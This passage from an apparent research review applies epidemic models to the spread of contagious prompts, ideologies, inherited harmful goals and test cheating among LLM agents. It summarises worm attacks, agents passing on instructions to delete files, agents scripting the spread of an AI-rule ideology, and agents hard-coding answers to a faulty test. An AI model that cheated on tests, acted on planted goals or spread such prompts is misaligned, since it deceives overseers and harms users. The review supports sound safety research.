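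Other agent programs are vulnerable besides OpenClaw. After the researchers adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) infected chains of three agents in each of three other test set-ups, whose programs they did not name, and a chain that crossed from one program to another. The infection spread without human action after the first message, because the agents regularly reread their own task files and sent messages based on them. Because the paper reports chains that worked, its results add evidence that such spread is possible but cannot be used to estimate T.

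### From transmission to outbreaks

How often outbreaks occur depends on how often a contagious prompt enters a population, how many contacts follow, and how likely each contact is to transmit it. Attack tests mainly measure the likelihood of transmission, because the researchers planted every first infection and usually set the contact pattern (random pairs, a fixed line of agents or an arranged meeting). They also designed their prompts to spread, so the measured probabilities apply to a capable attacker's prompts and could be much too high for a mistake or bad habit that nobody designed.

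In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured separately how likely agents are to start misbehaving and how likely they are to continue misbehaviour they inherit. They gave agents 20 tasks either normally or with a record of harmful work already in progress. Agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, depending on the model set-up, and in 40–95% of tasks with the harmful record. The rate of harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher with the harmful record than when agents were asked directly to do the same harm.

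A behaviour can thus rarely start spontaneously but still have a high transmission probability. But an agent that did no harm in 20 tasks could still have a true rate as high as about 14%, and even a far lower rate would produce frequent starts in a large population working all day. Wu and colleagues supplied the harmful records themselves, using a model modified to produce them, and did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on.

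### Exact copies and yes-or-no vulnerability

Epidemic models suited computer worms partly because the worms copied themselves exactly and because a machine was either vulnerable or not. The image in *Agent Smith* is also copied exactly, as are worms that pass on a link to a fixed file, so content filtering should work against both.

A prompt can still spread when agents rewrite it instead of copying it exactly. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi counted only identical copies in their tests of Morris II but noted that a partial copy could also work. Zha and Wang found that prompts designed to survive summarizing and paraphrasing kept more of their ability to spread than ordinary ones. Such a prompt would be hard to filter because its wording changes as it spreads, as the code of a polymorphic computer worm does.

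The assumption that an agent is either vulnerable or immune came closest to holding in *Agent Smith*'s less diverse conversations. Four versions of the attack gave identical cumulative infection counts at rounds 8, 16 and 24, presumably because nearly every possible transmission succeeded and the counts depended only on how agents were randomly paired. Elsewhere, the same model could resist a worm on one attempt and accept it on the next, or refuse it in a message but install it as a skill. An epidemic model of such agents therefore needs a separate transmission probability for each language model and route, and also for each hop if agents rewrite the text.

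## Chain experiments: ideas and goals passed from agent to agent

Most attack tests measure one step, from an agent the researchers infected to a clean one. Whether an outbreak grows also depends on how well each newly infected agent infects another. A chain experiment measures this by using the agents infected in each round as the sources for the next.

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their chains in three steps:

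1. Write an idea into one agent's SOUL.md, the file that loads into its system prompt, and let this agent meet N clean agents in separate conversations.
2. Inspect the clean agents' files afterwards. Discard the agents that stayed clean and wipe the contexts of the rest.
3. Divide N fresh agents evenly among the newly infected ones, and repeat.

With N = 10 and two newly infected agents, each would meet five fresh ones. The infected share at each hop estimates the transmission probability at that point in the chain. The number of fresh agents is fixed at N per hop because the number of conversations would multiply at each hop if every infected agent met N others. But if only one or two agents catch the idea at some hop, all later infections descend from them. The published error bars treat the previous hop's outcome as fixed, so whole chains vary more than the bars show.

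Because the test of infection looked at files, an agent that agreed warmly in conversation but saved nothing counted as clean.

A language model wrote the ideas and repeatedly revised them, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best in short trials. The infection rates therefore apply to texts selected for contagiousness, mostly on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### A coding team in two layouts

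Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether ideologies spread in a team of six agents with a shared coding project. One agent had the ideology in its system prompt and could only send private messages. The other five had 30 turns each, in which they took tasks from a queue, shared files and messaged one another. Two of the ideologies were harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (world dominance by one country, and rule by AI over humans). The researchers measured infection by grading final memory files, as described earlier.

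The infected agent could message all five teammates in one layout but only one in the other, and that teammate had to pass the ideology on to the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the ideologies in the second layout, mostly because transmission failed at the second hop. This is partly because the researchers had evolved the texts in the first layout, where they only had to persuade direct contacts. The difference also shows that the first layout is a poor test of whether an ideology can cause an outbreak, because one agent can convert all five teammates itself even if none of them can infect anyone else.

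The harmless ideologies spread more widely than the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible to the ideology of AI rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune. DeepSeek was the only model that did not record the AI welfare ideology in its memory file, apparently because it was bad at using the file. In a test based on files, a model can therefore appear resistant when it is only bad at using them.

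Adoption changed agents' behaviour. Gemini agents infected with the AI-rule ideology often wrote scripts to preserve or spread it, though truly harmful actions were rare. Infected agents also discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined.

### Transmission at each hop, and the threshold

The main chain measurements used a different set of four ideas, each an instruction to perform some action, ranging from saving a short advertisement to deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the early drop mainly to the default text in the fresh agents' SOUL.md files, which mixed with the idea when the agents saved it. The first agent's file had contained only the idea.

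The outcome of a meeting depended on where the infected agent carried the idea:

| Source of infection | Share of infected agents | Partner infected | Source failed to pass it on | Partner failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, idea in SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, idea in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

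The average transmission probability after the first hop is

T = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

If an infected agent meets *c* fresh agents, it infects cT of them on average, so R0 = cT. The number of new infections grows only if *c* is more than 1/T, which is about two. It would halve at every hop if each infected agent met one fresh agent, and grow by half if each met three.

Measuring only the first hop would have given T = 0.61 and a threshold of about 1.6 meetings. The agents that the researchers infected almost always tried to spread the idea, whereas later agents with the idea in SOUL.md did not try in nearly a quarter of meetings. When they did try, they succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the first agent. Later agents were therefore less likely to bring up the idea, but there is no sign that it had become less persuasive.

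The average of 0.50 gives the exact threshold only if new infections split 88 to 12 between the two kinds of file regardless of which kind the source had. If agents carrying the idea in another file mostly led others to store it outside SOUL.md too, agents carrying it in SOUL.md would soon account for nearly all infections. The threshold would then be 1/0.55, or about 1.8 meetings. This is close to the 2 meetings that the average gives, but the average could be much further off in a population that stored ideas in many different places.

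The threshold also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its SOUL.md, it deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, but less so when SOUL.md held no real instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability doesn't reliably predict resistance. Some of these differences may arise because the researchers had evolved the texts on Haiku, but that can't fully explain Sonnet's immunity, since attempts to evolve texts against Sonnet also failed. In a population where half the agents were immune like Sonnet and the rest had T = 0.50, an infected agent would need to meet about four others for the text to keep spreading, because half the agents it met couldn't be infected.

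### Contacts that the experiment supplies

The chain measures how many meetings an idea needs to spread, but not how many would occur if the software didn't arrange them. The software also gave each agent ten turns and announced in the opening message that another agent was available. Most agents had little else to do. A transmission probability of 0.50 therefore applies to long private conversations between agents with free time.

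Giving agents work reduced infection. In transcripts of failed transmissions, an infected agent often started on project files left from its previous session and forgot to mention the idea. In epidemic terms, work seems to have reduced the number of contacts in which the idea came up more than it reduced susceptibility. Agents whose SOUL.md said that their identity was not yet defined were easier to infect than those with the default text. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt made agents almost totally immune.

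Infection rates also dropped substantially when the opening message described the meeting as part of an "agent network". Agents trusted their partners less in this setting, even though they could talk as freely as before. To test a fuller version of such a network, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and let six agents fill it with posts. Each hop then had two phases. In the first, a clean agent read the network with the contagious post at the top. If it saved the idea, it entered the second phase, in which the software wiped its context, added two hours' worth of new posts and let it post again. That post became the source for the next clean agent.

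After extensive attempts with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers found no text, even a harmless one, that could infect an agent at the second hop. Some posts did infect a first reader, but that reader's own post mixed the idea with themes from the rest of the site, and no agent that read that version was infected. The one modest success was ordinary malware, an installation script that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md. Over one hop, it spread about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5.

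This test was harder than the direct chain, but not more realistic in every respect. The contagious post was always on top, which should have helped it spread, but agents often recognized the same few names when they returned and may have seen no point in repeating a message to people who had already read it. The result still matters for the threshold because a public post can reach far more agents than a conversation can. On a network like this one, *c* would be large and T close to zero after the first hop, so multiplying the number of readers on a social network by the 0.50 from private conversations would greatly overestimate the spread.

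The rate of contact can also limit spread when agents are easy to infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) released an attack in populations of 30 agents that passed files to one another, with three populations for each of four models. The attack infected 90–100% of agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 60–80% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The longest chains of infection ran to seven or eight hops. The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, rather than exponentially as in the early phase of the SI model. This suggests that the rate of file exchange limited the spread, because the whole population made only a limited number of exchanges per step, however many agents were infected. Differences in susceptibility between models appeared mainly later, when infections levelled off among Luna agents and approached full coverage among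 the others.

### When the idea changes on the way

In the chains with ideologies, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything likely to spread further, and scored its ideology separately.

The researchers began with the texts evolved in the coding team. The texts on AI rule and German dominance failed to infect even the first contact, and the one on concern for whales lasted only a few hops. The other three (AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance) survived all ten hops, but agents scored low on the questions about ideology, and the scores tended to fall along the chain. The researchers then evolved new texts on the chain itself. Some of these kept most of their ideology for ten hops, while others lost it but kept infecting new agents at the same rate.

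A text about American dominance began by claiming that the agents existed only because of American technology. Several hops later, agents were warning one another about depending on a type of processor and operating system, with no mention of America. A text about AI welfare lost its position on rights and became a promise to take the next agent seriously. The texts changed because agents retold the ideas in their own words, usually in a form that other agents would find more acceptable, and merged them with the default instructions in SOUL.md, which told them to be helpful and resourceful.

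A single R0 cannot describe an outbreak in which some infections lose the original ideology. Suppose each infected agent meets 2.5 others, each meeting passes on something contagious with probability 0.5, and 70% of what gets through still contains the original ideology. The reproduction number is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for the outbreak as a whole but 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875 for the ideology. After ten hops, one initial case leads to an average of about nine new infections in the latest generation, of which about 0.26 still carry the ideology. Researchers could therefore correctly report either growth or decline, depending on whether their test for infection counts anything contagious or only the original ideology.

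Neither number has to stay constant. If a changed version is passed on with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, its reproduction number is 1.5, and after ten hops its latest generation would have about 58 cases, compared with about nine for the older version. Epidemiologists give each strain its own transmission rate. This works when a laboratory can tell strains apart, but with ideas someone has to decide how much rewording counts as a new strain.

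The evolved texts often avoided the problem by including an instruction to copy them word for word. This helps to explain why infection rates for the four action texts stayed so steady.

The researchers looked for natural selection in chains of 20 hops with 20 meetings per hop. They wiped every file except SOUL.md between hops, so the whole text had to pass through that file. All four action texts reached the end. In two of them, changed versions appeared but died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. The other two accumulated changes. Most surviving copies of one kept only part of the text, while copies of the other split into a group that stayed fairly close to the original and a group that had diverged completely.

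In tests on fresh agents, some of the changed versions infected more agents than the originals had. Successful changes included naming an agent as the trusted source, adding a growing list of signatures and turning a command into a suggestion. The researchers tested each version in 50 meetings, which gives a standard error of up to seven percentage points, and picking the best of several versions favours lucky ones. Selection for contagiousness is plausible on this evidence, but its speed is unknown.

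### A bias that weakens along the chain

The ideas in these chains were explicit, so an agent could recognize and refuse them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a bias that agents passed on without naming it. They used the fact that telling a model to love a certain number can make it favour an unrelated animal. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to love the number 613 increased its preference for lions. This is related to subliminal learning, but the model isn't trained and the bias stays in its context.

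For each animal, the researchers tried every three-digit number and kept the ten with the strongest effect. They told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and to spread that love. Each agent wrote a message to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They threw out the conversations that mentioned the target animal, fewer than 1% of the total.

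Talking about almost any number changed which animals agents named, so the table uses conversations about randomly chosen numbers as the baseline. It gives the average rate of naming the target animal as a multiple of the rate after those conversations.

| Target animal | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
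| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Weckbecker and colleagues also report larger multiples, up to 7.2 at the last agent, but these compare the best of ten selected numbers with the average random number, which exaggerates the effect. At the last agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for three of ten animals. Letting replies travel back up the chain made no significant difference.

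An epidemic model would describe this badly because it assumes that a new case is as infectious as the one it came from, whereas here the effect weakened from each agent to the next. Such an outbreak could affect many agents slightly, but unless repeated exposures add up, it would fade within a few hops however many contacts each agent had. The ideologies in *Mind Viruses* could fade too, but the instruction to spread survived. In *Thought Virus*, agents could keep passing on the number while its effect on animal preferences shrank. The link between number and animal is also specific to each model, so in a mixed population an agent could acquire the preference for 613 without coming to prefer lions.

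The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared two kinds of numbers, those that had made the first agent more accurate on questions about common misconceptions and those that had made it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy between the two was 1.0 percentage point at the first agent, 0.6 at the second and 0.4 at the third. After talking about either kind of number, all three agents scored four to eight points below the model's normal accuracy, so the distraction reduced accuracy far more than the bias did.

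### Clean agents that inherit misbehaviour

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from a predecessor's notes or unfinished work, without a partner trying to persuade it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of sessions. In the first session, a system prompt gave an agent a bad goal, such as deleting the only copy of a team's documentation. The agent lacked the tool or opportunity to act on the goal, but it could write to a memory file. In the second session, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task received that file and had the means to carry out the goal.

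Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent did so in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only the agent's values and outlook, and zero when the first agent was neutral. Rates were lower for plainly harmful goals than for goals merely undesirable in context (48% against 68% with a stated goal, and 14% against 22% with values alone). Das and colleagues had searched for the prompt that worked best for each model and scenario, so these rates give little indication of how often such goals would arise naturally.

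A model can be more likely to inherit a goal from a different model than from a copy of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one harmful goal in one of eight runs when another copy of itself had written the memory, but in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had written it. In most such cases, the stronger model nearly always followed a note that the researchers planted directly. Its rate with its own notes was low because it seldom wrote notes that would pass on the goal. A population made up mostly of models that seldom write such notes could therefore still be vulnerable to a few that write them more often.

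The notes could also last. Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 sessions of unrelated work between author and successor. In five of the eight cases where the memory file grew substantially, the successor still acted on the goal at close to the maximum rate. The other three cases involved the most harmful goals in this test. In one of them, an intermediate session recognized the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, which ended the behaviour. Sessions could add to the memory but not delete from it, so real agents that can delete notes might recover sooner. These results bear mainly on the recovery rate, γ, because a file passed from one session to the next keeps the same agent infected. The file can spread the goal to other agents only if they share the memory.

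The evidence that the successor adopted a goal is weaker. The successor attempted the bad action in 72% of runs when it had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs when the action was unavailable or out of place. An agent pursuing the goal should have been better at waiting for an opportunity. In many runs, the successor may just have been following an instruction in its notes.

A model that takes over another's unfinished work can be influenced in a similar way, without any instruction. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models take over a simulated stock portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from maximizing profit towards reducing emissions. The newer models, all from 2025, had stayed on task when they managed the portfolio from the start. After taking over, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift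 and usually made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the settings tested.

Some of this inherited drift was inertia. In one variant, models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. This counts as drift because their instructions covered the whole budget, but these models had not adopted their predecessor's goal. All the models in the main takeover test continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so they might have ranked differently with a different history.

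Another problem with tests that present a misbehaving history as the model's own is that the model may realize someone else wrote it. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 about planted histories of serious misconduct, it denied having written 88% of them. If models behave better when they spot a planted history, such tests would underestimate how readily they continue their own misconduct. But a denial is weak evidence that the model has detected the planting. The study had no genuine histories of comparable misconduct as a control, and in a separate test on ordinary coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful transcripts. Wang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well models detected planted text and how often they resisted its direction. An epidemic model of inherited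 behaviour would need the rate at which agents continue the behaviour they inherit, regardless of where they think it came from, and tests with planted histories give only a rough estimate of that rate.

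## Exposure experiments: how many adopting peers it takes

In most of the chain experiments a clean agent met one infected partner at a time, so they measure how well a single source passes something on. They can't show whether a second source adds to the first. To find out, researchers set the number of adopting peers that an agent sees and plot the adoption curve. Under simple contagion, allowing for spontaneous starts, an agent with *n* adopting peers in view adopts with probability

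1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − β)^n

where p₀ is the chance of a spontaneous start and β is the chance that one peer transmits the behaviour. This curve is steepest at the first peer, unlike the S-shape of complex contagion.

### One accepted cheat

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments covering 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent had a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer.

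One experiment varied how many teammates in the shared record had cheated and received the label "accepted". Each condition had 78 agents. The last column is calculated from the first two using the formula for independent exposures.

| OpenAI model | No cheat in view | One | Three | Three, if exposures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
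| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect on all three models, and there is no sign of reinforcement. Terra's rate rose less than it would have if each exposure had acted independently, probably because three cheats on the same problem are much the same exposure, so whatever led an agent to resist the first also led it to resist the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. All 84 of its agents that could see an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

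The difference was larger in live teams, where 94% of agents cheated after seeing in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. But teams whose members had all been honest so far were probably working on the problems that tempted agents least, so the planted records in the table give a cleaner estimate of the effect of exposure.

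Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat if another agent had written it. In Vaid's comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied such cheats, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written for the experiment. A study that plants artificial examples could therefore badly underestimate how readily agents copy one another.

### Spontaneous starts

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the first 14 experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone and in a third of cases in the first round of teamwork. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they were given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

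Seeing honest work fail could also lead agents to cheat. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with 0% of those that saw an empty record. An epidemic model would have to count these cases as spontaneous starts, although other agents' work influenced them.

When cheating spreads this easily, it matters a great deal whether any agent starts. If each agent in a team of 16 independently had a 7% chance of starting to cheat, at least one would start 69% of the time. At 33%, a start would be almost certain. The main limit on cheating in such a team is how long it takes for the first agent to cheat, which the basic epidemic models leave out.

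### Permission or a method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, because it is a sign that the system tolerates cheating. It may also supply a method, since every honest solution fails and the cheat is working code that passes. Results for GPT-5.6 Luna from three of the experiments allow a rough comparison:

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
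|---|---|---|
| No sign of acceptance | 6% (4 of 68) | 64% (54 of 84) |
| Sign of acceptance | 44% (30 of 68) | 96% (81 of 84) |

Either one alone raised cheating substantially. If the two had worked independently, about 79% of agents with both would have cheated. The actual rate was 96%, which suggests that each makes the other more effective. The exact size of this interaction is uncertain because the conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether agents worked alone or in teams.

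Withdrawing the permission reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", in the record. At that rate, a rejected cheat that six teammates read would lead to about two more cheats.

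Supplying a method can't be the whole explanation either. The cheats written for the experiment also worked, yet few agents copied them. GPT-5.6 Luna could evidently cheat without an example, since 44% of its agents did so after reading the acceptance sentence. Copying also fell when a note disclosed that the test was faulty, from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for Terra, and from 95% to 81% for Luna. The note should have made no difference if agents were copying only to get working code. One plausible explanation is that agents treat acceptance by a check they know is broken as weak permission.

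The source of the approval seems to matter, because a teammate's endorsement made almost no difference. When the cheating teammate endorsed the cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the endorsement. Agents often cited the record's acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 1 means explicit permission, a small open model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so these scores only weakly support the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission.

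Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose office suppliers under an environmental rule that ruled out the cheapest vendors. Agents needed no special method to break the rule, since they could just pick a cheaper vendor. News of what had happened to a peer agent, such as being fined or escaping an audit, was among the pressures that produced large failures to comply. This fits the permission explanation, but a peer's escape is also evidence that the risk of a fine is low, so an agent might just be weighing costs.

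The carry-over to new problems, described earlier, is consistent with both explanations, because either a general trick or a sense of what is allowed could have stayed in the context and disappeared when a fresh agent took over.

### The networks of 256 agents

In the network experiment, each agent worked on one problem and saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none.

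Copying the planted cheaters can't explain most of the early cheating. In the networks without warnings, about 84 of 764 agents (11%) cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. The counts imply four such networks, and each planted cheater had six neighbours, so at most 24 agents could have copied one. The other 60 or so must have started some other way, perhaps after seeing honest neighbours fail. The later rise from 11% to 30% is better evidence of contagion, although agents who began cheating without copying anyone probably contributed too.

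Cheating also spread on only one of the two programming problems Vaid used. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks contained planted cheaters too. Changing only the problem can therefore lower the transmission probability from nearly one half to about zero.

On the problem where cheating did spread, it reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. Simple contagion predicts a difference in this direction, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect it. Judging by the counts, the comparison may include only two networks of each kind.

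### Beliefs that need several endorsers

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured adoption curves for claims that an agent can't check, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". They told the agent in the prompt how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the rest had not weighed in. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

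The curves were S-shaped, and Banerjee and Moghaddas summarize each by its threshold, the number of endorsing peers at which the chance of adoption reaches 50%. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the thresholds were 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Their main model, the even smaller Qwen2.5-3B, had thresholds of 3.3 peers for a 35-minute commute into Boston and 7.1 for a six-hour one.

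The number of endorsements needed also depended on their source and the agent's persona. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature after three endorsements from professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 from people known for spreading rumours. Agents with a credulous persona adopted claims after one endorsement, while sceptical agents never did. Telling the agent about a heat wave or a cold snap made it harder to convince that the temperature would be 22°C.

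Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that all these factors act through a single quantity, how well a claim coheres with what the agent already believes. One component explained 98% of the variation in thresholds across 27 combinations of claim, source and persona. This is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because their table of thresholds had only three rows, one per claim, and a sceptical persona or an unreliable source would raise the threshold for most claims even if there were several mechanisms.

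The prompt partly builds in the threshold. The standard persona was "a reasonable person" who tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, unless it is clearly false. An agent that follows this instruction should wait for several endorsements. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), had already found S-shaped curves with a prompt that asked agents to take their peers' responses into account. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed with it, while GPT-4o-mini switched when a minority disagreed. Both models got the same prompt, so its wording can't explain why their thresholds differed.

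### Clustered networks and lasting consensus

To see how such a belief spreads, Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents in networks where each had six neighbours on average. About 12% believed the claim at the start, and undecided agents reconsidered it at every step. With a claim of 36°C, the belief reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones, over 100 runs of each. It also spread further in clustered networks with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with the commuting claims (62% against 48%).

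This pattern, which Centola also found among people, is much better evidence of reinforcement than the shape of the curve. The result comes from a claim chosen near the tipping point, where the belief sometimes took over and sometimes failed. Far from that point, the belief spreads almost everywhere or almost nowhere, and clustering can make little difference.

The researchers also tested whether a consensus lasts. They added agents that never abandoned the belief, raised their share from zero to 40%, and then lowered it to zero again. Ordinary agents could now drop the belief as well as adopt it. Establishing a consensus took a considerable share of the committed agents, but once everyone believed the claim, the ordinary agents continued to believe it after the committed ones were removed. The gap between the rising and falling paths was widest for the implausible temperature.

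An SIS model can't produce this result because its recovery rate γ is constant. When the infection rate is lowered again, the infected share falls through the same values it took on the way up. In these networks, an agent's chance of abandoning the belief depends on how many of its neighbours still hold it, and at full consensus that chance is close to zero. The population then has two stable states, one with few believers and one with nearly all.

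However, no agent in the simulation argued against the claim or brought new evidence. Agents that believed it saw only how many peers still agreed. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon beliefs they were given in a prompt when another model challenges them, so one good counterargument might still break a consensus that lasts after outside pressure ends.

### Fractions, counts and content

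A threshold of three peers is the same as a threshold of 30% if every agent has ten peers, but the two differ on a real network, where the number of peers varies. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguished the two thresholds by asking Mistral-7B whether it would share a political post that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed had supported. They asked 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, with *k* as high as 155.

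Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. An agent with 20 contacts reached a 50% chance of sharing when about six of them (roughly 30%) had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts reached it at 12 to 18 (8–12%). When two of ten contacts had shared, the chance was at most 1%, but when 20 of 100 had, it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

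Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the model shared a post supporting gun ownership 82% of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network, where each agent had two contacts on average, the gun post's reach jumped from about 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the reach of the others grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers. The same model with the same prompt can therefore respond to one post almost as in a simple contagion and to another as if sharing required reinforcement.

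In these simulations, an agent that declined was asked again whenever another contact shared. If f(m, k) is the chance of sharing at a single decision, the chance of having shared by the time *m* contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing a post when one contact has shared it, 20% when two have and 30% when three have. If the agent first sees the post after all three have shared it and decides only once, it shares with probability 30%. If it instead decides anew after each contact shares, the probability that it eventually shares is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Predictions of an outbreak from a measured adoption curve can therefore be wrong if agents reconsider more or less often in the population than in the experiment.

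Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict cascades among 1,000 agents, and the predictions closely matched simulations in which the model made every decision. Predictions from a curve averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts were often badly wrong, especially on networks with hubs. Measuring the full response took about two million queries per post, and the measured response applies only to this model and prompt. The prompt told agents to maximize engagement, which may have made them more likely to share what was already popular.

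Records from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) reports that the chance of adopting a phrase or meme rose with exposure at a diminishing rate, and contrasts this with complex contagion. But the fitted equation describes the log-odds of adoption, and log-odds that rise at a diminishing rate can still give an S-shaped probability curve. If exposure is a plain count, the fitted chance rises from about 1% with no exposures to 3% after five, 9% after ten, 16% after 15 and 22% after 20, so it accelerates before it flattens. The data are observational, so mixed populations and shared interests could produce either shape.

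### Artificial agents compared with people

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) gave language models two surveys that people had already taken. Respondents chose among energy policies in the first and messaging apps in the second. They saw each option's features and the percentage of their friends who supported or used it. Feng and colleagues prompted five models with the age, education, income and other details of 277 people from the first survey and 284 from the second.

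From each respondent's choices they estimated an adoption threshold, the share of friends who must have adopted before the respondent does:

threshold = (U₀ − U_A) / γ

Here U₀ is the value of keeping things as they are, U_A is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the extra value of having all one's friends adopt it (not the recovery rate). In both surveys, all five models had lower average thresholds than people. Most of the models' thresholds were close to zero, while people's were concentrated near both extremes.

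A low threshold can come from strong social influence or from weak attachment to the status quo. The evidence for social influence is strong for most of the models. In the energy survey, friends' support accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 51% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-5 mini it was 12%, yet its average threshold was lower than people's. A model playing a person has no friends to lose touch with and no app to give up, so it may give less weight to the losses from switching than a person actually making the choice would.

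Feng and colleagues then simulated how policies and apps would spread through 18 friendship networks from American schools. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20% of the people and the first adopters were chosen at random, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users. These figures come from an old model, but newer models also increased adoption. Results from two of the models held up under four other versions of the prompt.

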